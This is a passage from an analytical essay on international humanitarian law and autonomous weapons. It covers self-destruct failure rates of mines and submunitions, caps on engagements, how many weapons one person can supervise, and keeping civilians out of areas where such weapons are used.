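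A proving ground differs from a battlefield in ways that affect the mechanism. Army manuals say scatterable mines become less reliable on sand, snow, slopes, vegetation and hard surfaces. Between 5% and 15% come to rest on their edges. Some artillery-delivered types do not arm unless they settle within 30 seconds of landing. The commander therefore needs a failure rate measured in conditions like those in her valley, as she did for the target profile.

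The 1996 protocol did not exist during the Gulf War, and its 10% limit covers only anti-personnel mines. If the limit had applied to all 118,000 mines, it would have allowed 11,800 to remain unexploded after 30 days. American mines could have failed a hundred times as often as the Pentagon claimed and still been well within the limit. A weapon that complies with such a rule may therefore leave behind many more live munitions than its users expect.

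The clearance workers also doubted that duds become safe with age. They told GAO that Gators had apparently exploded on their own more than a year after the war, when their batteries should have been dead for months. They suspected the desert heat was the cause. Self-deactivation stops a mine from reacting to people and vehicles, but it doesn't remove the explosive.

A timer is also of little use to people who do not know when it started. According to one Army report, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and ground units then drove into minefields they had not known about. GAO found no American casualties that the armed forces had attributed to American mines, though many casualties had unknown causes. The 1996 protocol requires the user to record the location, number and type of scattered mines, when they were laid and when they should self-destruct.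 States can also keep such information from outsiders. In 1996 a British minister claimed 99.9% reliability for the self-destruction of a scatterable anti-tank mine due to enter British service, but said that its maximum timed life was classified (Hansard (1996)).

### Submunitions in Lebanon

More careful field measurements exist for the M85, an Israeli submunition that an artillery shell scatters over a target. The M85 is designed to explode when it hits the ground, so it is not a mine or an autonomous weapon. But it has a self-destruction mechanism in case the impact fuze fails, and in 2007 many governments regarded it as the best of its kind. Manufacturers and the states that stocked it generally claimed a failure rate below 1%. British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed 0.74%.

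In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) examined sites in southern Lebanon where Israel had fired these shells the year before. Clearance teams had confirmed 19 such sites, and the researchers studied six in detail. At the three with enough evidence to calculate a failure rate, 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% of the submunitions had not exploded. Each shell holds 49 submunitions, so these rates left about five duds per shell, while a 1% rate would leave about one for every two shells.

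The sample is small, and it is somewhat skewed because teams reported only places where they had found duds. Another clearance organisation estimated a dud rate of 1.5–3% at a further site, though it expected a full search to find more duds. But King and colleagues lowered their figures by leaving out shells that had failed to open properly, including three that had scattered 43 duds at one site. The ground was mostly hard and the gun crews were professionals under little pressure, which should have made duds less likely. An average of exactly 10% for the whole war would be hard to defend, but a rate below 1% is not credible.

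| Munition | Claimed failure rate | Rate in use or testing | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gator mines, Kuwait, 1991 | 0.01% | At least 0.9%, if the duds were correctly identified | GAO |
| US scatterable mines, Army field manual | 0.01% | 2–5% | GAO |
| RAAM mines, Army study, 2000 | 0.01% | Over 7% with short timers, over 10% with long ones | GAO |
| M85, Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% | 4–8%, from one expert's recollection | King and colleagues |
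| M85, Lebanon, 2006 | Under 1% | 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% at three sites | King and colleagues |

The duds showed why the M85's self-destruction mechanism had not made up for failures of its impact fuze. Neither can work until a small slide inside the submunition moves. In many duds, the force of ejection had crushed the fuze, or another submunition or a fragment had hit it, before the slide moved, and this disabled both mechanisms. Testing had not revealed the problem because testers usually fire onto hard ground, where the impact fuze nearly always works and the self-destruction mechanism is seldom needed.

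The M85's figures do not measure how often a mine's timer fails. The M85 needs its self-destruction mechanism only after something has already gone wrong, whereas a mine normally self-destructs if nobody triggers it. In other weapons too, however, a back-up that shares parts with the main mechanism may add little, and tests can leave the back-up almost untried.

States had this study when they negotiated a ban on cluster munitions in 2008, and they did not exempt submunitions merely for having a self-destruction mechanism. The resulting convention permits weapons with fewer than ten submunitions only if they meet several conditions, including electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) explains that the group republished the study after Lithuania left the convention and claimed that the technology had improved. The group denies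 that any new submunition changes the conclusions. It is a humanitarian organisation that clears these weapons and campaigns against them, so it is not neutral, but its point about numbers does not depend on the technology. Israel fired around four million submunitions into Lebanon, so even a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds.

### The 1997 ban and the states that left it

In December 1997, 122 states signed a convention that bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. It applies to any mine that a person's presence, proximity or contact will set off, even one that blows itself up after four hours.

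The case for exempting self-destructing mines is stronger than campaigners sometimes allow. Most of the outrage about mines was over people who stepped on them years after a war. Of every 10,000 mines that met the 1996 limits, 10 would still work after four months, compared with nearly all of the older kind. Even the failure rates from Kuwait would leave far fewer mines, and most of those would have dead batteries. American doctrine also valued mines because they protect troops, slow an attacker and reduce the number of soldiers needed. The United States stayed outside the convention because it wanted mines to defend South Korea, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. When it sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, supporters again argued that self-destruction made them safer. The American Quaker lobby group FCNL (2021), in a briefing it has since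 updated, says the mechanisms often fail and leave the mines dangerous for decades. That seems overstated for mines that need a battery to work, though their explosive can remain dangerous.

There are therefore better arguments against an exemption than unreliability. A timer shortens the danger, but while a short-lived mine is active it explodes under a child as readily as under a soldier. Armies can also scatter thousands of such mines in minutes, far from any soldier who could mark them or warn people. An exemption would have been hard to police too. King and colleagues argued that nobody could reliably check whether cluster munitions met a maximum failure rate, and the same difficulty applies to mines. An inspector can check whether a state has anti-personnel mines much more easily than whether 90% of them would blow up on time.

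Likewise, a short operating time does not change what an autonomous weapon will do to the people it encounters, because that depends on its target profile. This is consistent with the ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people, however long the weapons operate.

Five states have since withdrawn from the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, citing the change in their security after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia never joined the convention. Lithuania's withdrawal took effect on 27 December 2025 and Finland's on 10 January 2026, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (2026). Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Estonia and Latvia have also left and that Poland was the last to go, on 20 February. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again, although Finland's president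 has said that his country will stockpile them and not use them in peacetime (Fakti.bg's *Finland withdraws from Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*).

Ukraine says it has suspended the convention for the duration of the war. Global Rift reports that Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the convention does not allow this. The United Nations cites indications of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024–2025, reported by *Landmine Monitor*, the annual survey by the campaign for the ban.

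In Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense*, the survey's ban policy editor warns that if these states use mines, clearing the land can take decades. Civilians made up 90% of recorded casualties in 2024, and almost half of those civilians were children. At least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). These figures cover all kinds of mines and other unexploded munitions, so they don't measure the danger from self-destructing mines in particular.

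The five states gave reasons related to Russia, and their departure is not evidence that self-destruction has become more reliable. Leaving makes the 1996 limits more important, because all five are parties to the amended protocol, and its rules on self-destruction and fenced minefields now govern mines that the 1997 convention had forbidden them to have.

### What self-destruction does to people nearby

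A mine that self-destructs explodes whether or not an enemy is near. According to the Army manual that GAO cites, American scatterable mines self-destruct when 80–100% of their set time has passed. Mines set for 48 hours therefore start exploding after 38 hours and 24 minutes. If an aircraft scatters 1,000 of them and nobody triggers any, about five explode as soon as they arm, because they fail a self-test. Between 20 and 50 fail to self-destruct. The remaining 950 or so explode over the last nine and a half hours. Mines set for 15 days explode over the last three days.

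People who know when a mine will self-destruct can stay away until then, but a villager who finds one on the road doesn't know the time. According to FCNL's *Understanding Landmines* (2020, since updated), weapons experts reported in March 2026 that the United States had dropped scatterable anti-tank mines over a village near Shiraz in Iran. The 1997 convention does not ban these mines, because vehicles are supposed to set them off. But FCNL points out that they endanger residents when they self-destruct hours or days later.

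The user can foresee these explosions, so she has to count the likely civilian harm from them when she assesses proportionality. The military advantage comes from the hours when the mines blocked the enemy, though destroying them also prevents the enemy from digging them up and reusing them. If the mines lie near houses, the explosions that destroy them could cause most of the civilian harm.

Deactivation avoids the explosion but leaves the explosive on the ground. Clearance teams cannot tell a dead mine from a live one at a distance, so American teams generally wait 22 days, about one and a half times the longest setting, and then blow up the remaining Gators remotely. Norwegian researchers simulated rough handling by putting M85 duds that had never armed, and that manufacturers called non-hazardous, into concrete mixers, and 19.4% exploded, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *"Dangerous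 dud rate" is misleading*. Deactivation is therefore safer for people nearby when the time runs out, while self-destruction is safer for those who later return to farm the land.

### From mines to drones

Unlike a mine, the commander's munition moves, has an engine and may have a radio link. A loitering munition cannot stay in the air for months. It comes down when its fuel or battery runs out, whatever its software does, just as a mine with a dead battery can no longer detect anything.

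Until then, a munition that fails to stop is much more dangerous than a mine that fails to stop. The mine stays where it is, and people may learn to avoid it, whereas the munition keeps looking for targets. If a munition has fuel for nine hours and a limit of 30 minutes, a failed timer gives it another eight and a half hours. Averaged over many launches,

average search time = set limit + failure rate × (endurance − set limit)

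The 1996 protocol allows 10% of mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. If 30-minute timers on munitions failed at that rate, and each failed munition kept searching until its nine hours of fuel ran out, the average search would last 81 minutes. With a 1% failure rate it would last 35 minutes. With only one hour of fuel, it would last 33 minutes even at the 10% rate. The 10% figure would therefore be far too lenient in a treaty on munitions with long endurance. Limiting the fuel left once the search begins may protect people better than a demanding standard for the timer, though it would also prevent the commander from extending the search.

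Few armies could afford to fly 3,000 loitering munitions to prove a failure rate of one in 1,000. They can test the timer on the ground thousands of times without using up a munition, but this would miss faults that arise only in flight. The M85 suggests that a reviewer should check whether the timer, the boundary check and the recognition software all run on one computer, because a fault in that computer could disable every safeguard and leave the munition flying.

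The 1907 convention may be a better model for moving weapons than the 1996 limits, because it requires weapons to become harmless after certain events. A munition that has lost its target resembles a torpedo that has missed, and one that has left its search area resembles an anchored mine that has broken loose. Unanchored mines must become harmless within an hour of the loss of control, so a similar rule for a drone would start a countdown when its radio link fails. But the one-hour limit was chosen for drifting mines, and a drone flying at 150 km/h would travel 150 km in that time.

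Unlike a mine, a drone can also return, fly to an empty field or come down in the sea when its time is up. But it must navigate correctly to do this, and jamming may prevent that. If it destroys itself in the air wherever it happens to be, fragments and wreckage fall on whoever is below. If it comes down with its warhead intact, it becomes a dud, and the commander may have no idea where it is, unlike a user who has recorded the area of a minefield.

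Most of these differences disappear when a drone lands beside a road and waits for a vehicle. It saves its battery, so it may stay for days, and people walk past it. Under the 1996 protocol, a mine is a munition that lies on or near the ground and is meant to go off when a person or vehicle touches it or comes close, and such a drone arguably fits. In that case the rules on mines would apply directly, including the limits on anti-personnel mines if the drone's main targets are people.

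Unlike a timer, recall lets the commander stop the attack ten minutes in because a ceasefire has begun or a school bus has turned into the valley. American officers' reports on the Gulf War recommended a similar control for mines, with scatterable mines that troops could switch off and on again. But recall depends on a working link, which a timer doesn't need.

Under the GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, states should make sure that someone can switch an autonomous weapon off in time "and/or" that it has a built-in way to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a munition that relies entirely on its radio link would qualify, and so would one that nobody can call back. The draft also sets no failure rate and requires no back-up, although the 1996 protocol does both for scattered anti-personnel mines. Requiring both safeguards would be better for any weapon that an enemy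 is likely to jam, because if the link fails ten minutes into the search, only the munition's own mechanism can stop it at 30 minutes.

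## Limiting how many targets may be engaged

A working timer ends the commander's attack after 30 minutes, but it does not limit how much the attack can destroy before then. Each loitering munition can strike only once, but if she launches 40 of them over the valley, they may make 40 strikes in half an hour, at places she did not choose. She can prevent this by setting a numerical limit, but its effect depends on what she counts.

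### What to count

The ICRC's proposed cap on engagements applies to each autonomous weapon separately. It limits the damage that one faulty naval gun, or one vehicle with 20 missiles, can do, but it hardly restricts loitering munitions, because an army that wants more strikes can launch more of them.

Limiting the number of weapons per activation closes this gap because it limits how many strikes can follow from one person's judgement at one moment. An officer could still activate ten munitions and another ten a minute later, so the limit protects people only if she reassesses the situation before each activation.

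Limiting the number of weapons per supervisor is meant to give that person time to review each strike and stop it if necessary. A cap on the total force used in an operation bounds the combined harm, whoever activates the weapons. Without a cap on the total, 20 officers allowed 20 munitions each could together send 400 over the same valley.

The 2008 cluster munitions convention's limit of fewer than ten submunitions is a precedent for a numerical cap, and was meant partly to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area. But the limit applies to each munition, so a battery that fires 24 BONUS shells, with two submunitions each, can release 48 without breaking the rule.

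Diplomats call all this "scale", but use the word inconsistently. The ICRC lists limits on scale, including the number of engagements, separately from limits on time and area. In the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the "scale of the operation" also includes the types of target, the duration and the area. A state could therefore shorten the operating time, set no cap on strikes, and argue that it had restricted the scale.

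It is also unclear what counts as one weapon when many operate together. The expert group's September 2026 definition covers a combination of weapons and components "operating together". Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. The new wording could cover a network in which different sensors and weapons combine for each strike, so it may be impossible to say in advance what the system consists of. Fifty drones that share data might be one system or 50, so a limit of one engagement per system could allow one strike or 50.

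Counting targets instead of engagements would cause a similar problem. A definition in the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), a bill on autonomous weapons, covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. This distinction makes sense because someone who picks a formation can know where it is and what surrounds it. But if a rule counted the formation as one target, the weapon could attack every tank in it. A cap should therefore count engagements and apply to each activation.

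### One judgement for many attacks

The legal case for a cap is that IHL requires a judgement about each attack. The ICRC counts two missiles that a weapon fires together at one radar as one attack, and two fired at separate radars as two attacks. A commander who activates 40 munitions against separate targets therefore makes one decision that has to be lawful for each of 40 attacks.

Ten states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, hold that attackers should assess military advantage from the attack as a whole. The ICRC allows this when strikes are part of a concerted attack, but insists that the attack as a whole be a finite event with defined limits. A cap on the number of targets helps to define those limits. An open-ended order to hit any radar that appears during a campaign has no such limits, so the commander would have to justify each strike separately.

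A low average of expected civilian casualties per strike can hide an unlawful strike. Suppose a commander expects 20 strikes to cause 5.9 civilian casualties in total, or about 0.3 each. Nineteen of them would cause an expected 0.1 casualties each, and the other, against a radar next to a school, would cause an expected four. IHL gives no formula for deciding how many casualties are excessive, but if four are excessive for that radar, the low average does not make the strike lawful.

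Each additional strike also tends to bring less military advantage. Suppose that aircraft can pass safely once four of the valley's six radars are gone. Destroying the other two achieves much less, so a cap of four would fit her purpose. But some munitions fail, and if each succeeds 70% of the time, she has to launch eight for a better than 90% chance of at least four successes. If all eight work and each picks a different target, at least two will have no radar left to attack and may strike something else. Calling off the remaining munitions after the fourth success would be better, but that requires a working link or munitions that communicate with one another.

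Article 51(5)(a) of Protocol I classifies as indiscriminate any bombardment, by whatever method, that treats several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians as a single objective. The rule responded to the area bombing of the Second World War, when air forces treated whole districts as single targets and destroyed the homes between the factories. The article does not specify how far apart the objectives must be, but the United States understood "clearly separated" to mean far enough apart to attack individually.

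This rule arguably does not cover a commander who sends 40 munitions over a town to destroy military lorries. Each munition would be aimed at one vehicle and none at the homes in between, so she is not literally bombarding the town as a single objective. This reading seems right for accurate weapons. It becomes less convincing as errors increase, because 40 munitions that often hit civilian vehicles would harm the town much as area bombing does. States have already extended the rule to weapons that fire without an operator, by repeating it for mines in the 1996 mines protocol. The article does not set a maximum number of strikes, but it supports the principle behind a cap, that an attacker may not treat separate objectives as one to avoid assessing each.

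Large numbers also make precautions harder. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are using AI to attack at a speed and scale that can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible. It argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. The same applies to a commander who launches more munitions than her staff can assess. The law requires only feasible precautions, but launching fewer munitions was feasible, even if no further precautions were feasible once 40 were in the air.

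### Independent and shared errors

A cap also bounds the damage from errors. Suppose that 1% of engagements go wrong. (The HALO Act's term "unintended engagement" includes strikes that cause unlawful levels of collateral damage, so a strike on the right target can count as an error too.) If the commander allows 50 engagements, she should expect half a wrong one on average. If the errors are independent, meaning that one munition's error does not make another's more likely, the chance of at least one is

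1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Three or more errors would occur in about 1.4% of such attacks, and 50 practically never.

Now suppose that all 50 munitions run the same software, which has a fault that appears only in certain conditions, such as low sun on wet roads. Those conditions have a 1% chance of occurring, and when they do, every munition attacks the wrong thing. The average is still half a wrong engagement per attack, but 99 attacks out of 100 would be free of errors and all 50 strikes would go wrong in the other.

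| Engagements allowed | Average number wrong | Chance of any error, if independent | Chance of any error, if shared | Number wrong if the shared fault appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 39% | 1% | 50 |
| 500 | 5 | 99% | 1% | 500 |

A commander who considered only how likely each munition was to err would prefer munitions that err less often, even if they share a fault. She also needs to consider how many could go wrong together, which a cap on the number of targets limits whatever the cause. Testing may not reveal a shared fault, because a thousand successful flights in dry weather don't show how the munitions will perform over wet roads.

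Most errors probably fall between these extremes. The overly broad missile criteria that contributed to the Tornado's loss in 2003 would have affected any Patriot battery using them, but only when a friendly aircraft matched them. Munitions that exchange data can also spread a mistake, for example if one reports a bus as a troop carrier and the others act on the report. The ICRC adds that complex swarms may show emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of many units and which their makers may not foresee. It doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate such a swarm's effects.

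The commander can reduce the danger from a shared fault by launching five munitions, checking what they hit, and only then launching the rest. If the fault affects every munition, five strikes go wrong instead of 50. If it affects one strike in five, the first five have about a two-in-three chance of revealing it. She needs independent evidence, such as footage from another drone, because the faulty software may report a bus it hit as a destroyed target. The pause also gives other radar crews time to switch off their radars and hide.

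A cap does not lower the error rate. In the earlier example, where a munition's software accepted 18 right vehicles and about 20 wrong ones, stopping after ten strikes would mean striking about five right vehicles and five wrong ones.

### How many weapons one person can supervise

Suppose a supervisor needs 30 seconds to check a strike, and each munition finds a possible target once every ten minutes on average. Ten munitions would take up half her time, and 20 would take up all of it. But possible targets do not arrive evenly. If ten munitions detect vehicles in a convoy at once, she will not start checking the last one for four and a half minutes. If the munitions strike unless she vetoes them, most of those strikes will go ahead unchecked. The number of munitions she can supervise therefore depends on how many targets appear at the busiest times, and is well below 20.

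Governments have avoided setting a ratio of weapons to supervisors. American policy requires "appropriate" levels of human judgement over the use of force, and according to a government paper cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, no fixed level suits every context. In a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the expert group's text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase. A single ratio for all weapons would be arbitrary, since a ship's crew watching one gun does a different job from an officer watching drones over a town. But a tester could measure how many munitions of a given type a person can supervise before she starts missing errors planted in the test, and a unit could adopt that number as its limit.

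### The fear of mass killing

Some people worry about how many targets autonomous weapons could attack, even if the weapons work perfectly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that small autonomous weapons would be weapons of mass destruction. Killing thousands of people with rifles takes many willing people, who need transport, food and orders, and piloted drones need pilots. If drones select their own targets, one person can launch as many as he can pay for. Russell thinks such weapons might be more tempting than nuclear ones because they leave buildings standing and can single out a group, such as men of military age. The film *Slaughterbots* (2017), to which he contributed, shows palm-sized drones hunting people by face recognition.

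Paul Scharre, who co-wrote the 2015 introduction to autonomy, disputed the film's scenario. Nets, walls and jammers can stop small drones, and because the drones cannot fly for long, someone has to bring them close to the victims. He also doubted that governments would mass-produce them for killing civilians, or that terrorists could get them in such numbers.

The doubts about production look weaker now that Ukraine has ordered drones by the million, though almost all of those drones needed pilots. The point about defences still holds for soldiers and guarded buildings, but less so for a town that does not expect an attack.

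Mass killing has never needed advanced technology. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered more than half a million people in about 100 days, many of them with machetes. But this took an enormous number of participants, and Russell expects autonomy to remove that constraint.

Even if Russell is right, his argument does little to support a cap on engagements, because nobody planning a massacre would obey one. It better supports banning autonomous weapons that target people and controlling who can make and buy them in quantity.

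### Salvoes and swarms in 2025 and 2026

Very large drone attacks have become common, but in most of the documented ones people chose the targets. On the night of 6–7 September 2025, Russia launched 810 drones and decoys at Ukraine, according to the Ukrainian air force, the largest such attack of the war until then. These drones mostly fly to preset coordinates. Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 relied on people more directly. President Zelensky said it involved 117 drones and the same number of operators.

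Weapons in a salvo fly at about the same time, while those in a swarm also exchange data and adjust to one another. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used swarm software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations. A typical group was three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs. People set the target, and the drones coordinated when each would strike. Under the ICRC's definition, this coordination among a few drones would not make them autonomous weapons if people had chosen the specific target.

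The evidence of autonomous target selection in 2026 is mainly about individual drones, such as the type Russia used against the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to growing reports of autonomous weapons on the battlefield, but News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how much people were involved in a given attack. Large numbers and autonomous target selection are therefore documented mostly in different weapons. Much of the difference is software, so an army could combine the two faster than it could build a new kind of aircraft, and outsiders might not notice at first.

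### Defence against mass attack

The military objection to caps is that the attacker decides how many missiles a defender has to stop. If a ship's gun may engage only ten missiles and twelve arrive, the last two get through, and the crew may die because of a rule meant to protect civilians. People also cannot approve hundreds of interceptions one by one when the missiles arrive within minutes.

The usual reply is that the cap should exempt guns that defend ships against missiles. An incoming missile is plainly military and carries no people, the gun's ammunition already limits how many it can engage, and a crew can watch the whole engagement. The gun's other limits would remain, and IHL would still apply to every interception. The ICRC's proposal contains no such exemption, but it does not specify a number either, so a state could set the limit for a ship's gun at the size of its magazine.

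This is a good answer for missiles, although a system with that task misidentified the Tornado and killed its crew. A defensive weapon near civilian flights therefore needs a way to detect errors. For example, the weapon's operators could have to confirm that a raid is under way after the first few interceptions, since a burst of engagements when nobody has reported an attack may indicate a fault.

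Deciding where the exemption should end is harder. Interceptor drones defend a town by hunting other drones, but they may search a large area where civilian aircraft also fly. An army facing a column of tanks would call its loitering munitions defensive too. Defining the exemption by target, as uncrewed munitions in flight, would be safer than defining it by purpose, because almost any army can describe what it is doing as defence.

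The commander's 40 munitions would then still be subject to a cap even if she were defending the valley against an invasion. This could weaken the defense of a small army that relies on cheap munitions to stop a larger one. The small army could still activate its munitions in groups and assess the situation before activating each one, if it has enough officers and the enemy leaves them enough time.

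## Choosing settings where civilians are absent

A cap on engagements limits how much a faulty munition can destroy, but it doesn't affect whether anyone is nearby when it strikes. The commander can influence that by choosing where to use the weapon. The ICRC wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to "situations where civilians or civilian objects are not present".

### None present, none expected, or outside towns

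The limit could mean three things. "No civilians present" depends on who is actually there at the moment of each strike. "No civilians expected" depends on what the user can foresee when she activates the weapon. "Outside populated areas" depends on the place, regardless of who is there that day.

The ICRC's wording requires civilian objects as well as civilians to be absent. Read literally, it would exclude a desert with a water pipeline, a stretch of seabed with a telephone cable and any valley with an empty farmhouse, which leaves few places on land. The ICRC's paper also varies between "civilians or civilian objects" and "civilians and civilian objects", so a drafter would have to choose one. The sensible reading is probably that no civilian or civilian object may be where the weapon could hit or damage them.

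Even then, a user can rarely know that an area is empty. Suppose the 50 households in the commander's valley have been told to leave, and for each house there is a 2% chance that someone stayed. She can say of any one house that it is almost certainly empty. But the chance that somebody is still in the valley is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

If her search area contained only five of the houses, the chance would be about 10%. A small search area therefore makes it much easier to support the claim that civilians are absent.

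"No civilians expected" fits existing law better, because IHL judges attackers by what they could foresee. But a commander who has not looked may expect no civilians, so the rule would need to require evidence that they are absent, such as recent footage of the whole area, and not just a lack of reports.

"Outside populated areas" is the easiest version to check, since a reviewer can do it with a map, but it is also the most permissive. It allows attacks on a road between two towns, which may carry more civilians at noon than a village has residents. A treaty could ban activating autonomous weapons over populated areas as a minimum, and still require users to have grounds for expecting no civilians when they activate them outside those areas.

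### Who is in the places that look empty

Merchant ships, fishing boats, ferries, yachts and migrants in small boats all use the high seas. Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, but many small boats carry no transmitter, and captains sometimes switch theirs off in a war zone to avoid attack. Civilian vessels may therefore be nearby even when a commander's screen shows none. She can be fairly confident that no civilians are present far from shipping lanes and fishing grounds, but warships often operate close to the lanes to protect or block trade.

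Far fewer civilians are under water, mainly divers near the coast and the crews of a few research and tourist submersibles. The people most at risk are on the surface. In 1990 the British submarine HMS Trenchant caught the nets of the trawler Antares in the Firth of Clyde and dragged the boat under, killing its crew of four. Cables and pipelines also cross the seabed. Still, the claim that civilians are absent is probably strongest for a weapon that reacts only to submarines in deep water.

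Deserts have fewer people than towns, but their inhabitants and travellers gather at wells and along the few roads, which armies also need. In 1991, coalition aircraft hunting for missile launchers in western Iraq also hit Jordanian tanker lorries on the desert road from Baghdad, killing some of the drivers. In May 2004, American forces attacked a gathering at Mukaradeeb, near the Syrian border, and killed about 40 people. Survivors and Iraqi officials said it was a wedding party. The Americans said they had struck a hideout for foreign fighters, and General James Mattis asked who would hold a wedding in the middle of the desert. Whatever the truth about the target, his question shows how easily people can treat a remote setting as evidence about who is there.

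Civilians can be present even along fortified front lines, where soldiers and fences seem to offer more control. South Korea has a farming village inside the demilitarised zone that separates it from the North. In Ukraine, Bakhmut had about 70,000 inhabitants before the full-scale invasion, and a few thousand remained in March 2023, after months of fighting in and around the city. People who stay in such places are often old or ill, or are looking after someone who is. They spend much of their time in cellars, out of view of drone cameras.

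### Two airliners

Authorities can clear civilians from the sky faster than from any of these places, because airliners file flight plans and their crews talk to controllers. On 11 September 2001, American controllers got more than 4,000 aircraft onto the ground in under three hours. But someone has to order the airspace closed, and air-defence crews have twice shot down airliners when nobody had done so.

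On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The Airbus, on a scheduled flight to Dubai, was climbing along a published air route, and its transponder was sending a civilian code. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter descending towards them, and the captain ordered two missiles fired. All 290 people on board died.

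The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing. Boulanin and colleagues cite the case as an example of under-trust, in which operators disregard accurate information from a machine. The Patriot crew that destroyed the Tornado in 2003 made the opposite mistake of trusting inaccurate information.

The ship had also tried to warn the aircraft. Most of its radio calls went out on a military emergency frequency that the Airbus could not receive. The calls on the civilian frequency addressed an unidentified aircraft by its course and speed, so even if the pilots heard them, they could have thought the ship was calling another aircraft. The air route above the gunfight was still open, and the pilots had no reason to think they were flying into a battle.

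On 8 January 2020, an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 a few minutes after it left Tehran for Kyiv, killing 176 people. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. According to Iran's accident investigators, the unit had not realigned its equipment after moving, so the directions its system showed were wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport but seemed to be approaching the city. The operator took it for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and fired without permission. Canada and Ukraine criticised the investigators' report as incomplete, but no one disputes that Iran had left its airspace open to airliners that morning.

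Iran had relied on a narrower safeguard, requiring military controllers to clear each airliner before departure. They cleared this one, but that did not protect the passengers, because the unit that fired was out of contact and did not connect the object on its screen with a flight that another office had approved.

People decided to fire in both cases, so neither was an attack by an autonomous weapon. They still show that civilian aircraft may fly near a battle. Before activating an autonomous air-defence weapon, a commander should find out whether the aviation authorities have closed the airspace, and up to what height. In July 2014, Ukraine had closed the airspace over its eastern regions only below 32,000 feet. Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was flying at 33,000 feet when a missile destroyed it and killed 298 people.

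### Declaring a zone

If civilians may be present, the commander's side can try to keep them away. At sea and in the air, the usual method is an exclusion zone, an area that a warring state declares closed to some or all traffic. Boulanin and colleagues include declaring and enforcing such zones among the ways to control a weapon's surroundings. Enforcement is needed because a ship that never receives the announcement may still sail in.

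The San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare by lawyers and naval officers, is not a treaty, but navies use it widely. It provides that the same law applies inside a declared zone as outside, and that a state cannot escape its duties by declaring one. The zone may not be larger or last longer than military necessity strictly requires. The state must publicly announce its location, duration and restrictions, and must provide safe passage for neutral ships and aircraft where they need it. A neutral trawler inside the zone is still a civilian ship. Its presence there may raise suspicion, but an attacker needs more than that to treat it as a military objective.

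On 12 April 1982, during the Falklands War, Britain declared a zone with a radius of 200 nautical miles around the islands, closed to Argentine warships and naval auxiliaries. From 30 April the same circle, about 431,000 km², became a "total" exclusion zone. Britain announced that it would regard any military or civil ship or aircraft there without its permission as supporting the Argentine occupation and therefore as hostile.

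That presumption is hard to reconcile with the rule the San Remo Manual stated twelve years later. The presumption did little harm to neutral shipping, largely because few neutral ships had any reason to be in the zone. But some 1,800 islanders lived at the centre of the zone and could not leave. British shelling killed three of them in Stanley shortly before the Argentine surrender.

On 2 May a British submarine sank the cruiser General Belgrano outside Britain's exclusion zone, killing 323 people. The ship was a military objective by nature wherever it sailed, and Britain had warned Argentina on 23 April that it might also act against threatening ships elsewhere. The zone was a notice to shipping and did not limit where Britain could use its weapons. An autonomous weapon needs its own boundary, because an exclusion zone may be far larger than the area the weapon's user has assessed.

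On its voyage south, the British task force also came close to shooting down an airliner. Its commander, Admiral Sandy Woodward, recalled in his memoirs that his ships were ready to fire at a high-flying aircraft they took for an Argentine Boeing 707 that had been shadowing them. Before giving the order, he asked whether the aircraft was on an airline route. It was a Brazilian airliner flying from South Africa to Rio de Janeiro. Civilians were present even in the nearly empty South Atlantic, and the passengers were saved because a person thought to check a chart.

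### Warning people to leave

On land, a commander can put up fences and signs, broadcast warnings or ask residents to leave. Article 57 of Protocol I requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". The ICRC adds that the law may require an attacker to use another weapon instead of an autonomous one if the other weapon would allow a warning and so reduce the harm.

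A warning also reaches the enemy. The crew of a mobile radar will drive it away if they learn that an attack is coming, which is why the law allows for circumstances in which surprise matters. A warning to leave the whole valley reveals less than a warning about one target, but it is harder on the residents, who may have to stay away for weeks without knowing whether anything will happen.

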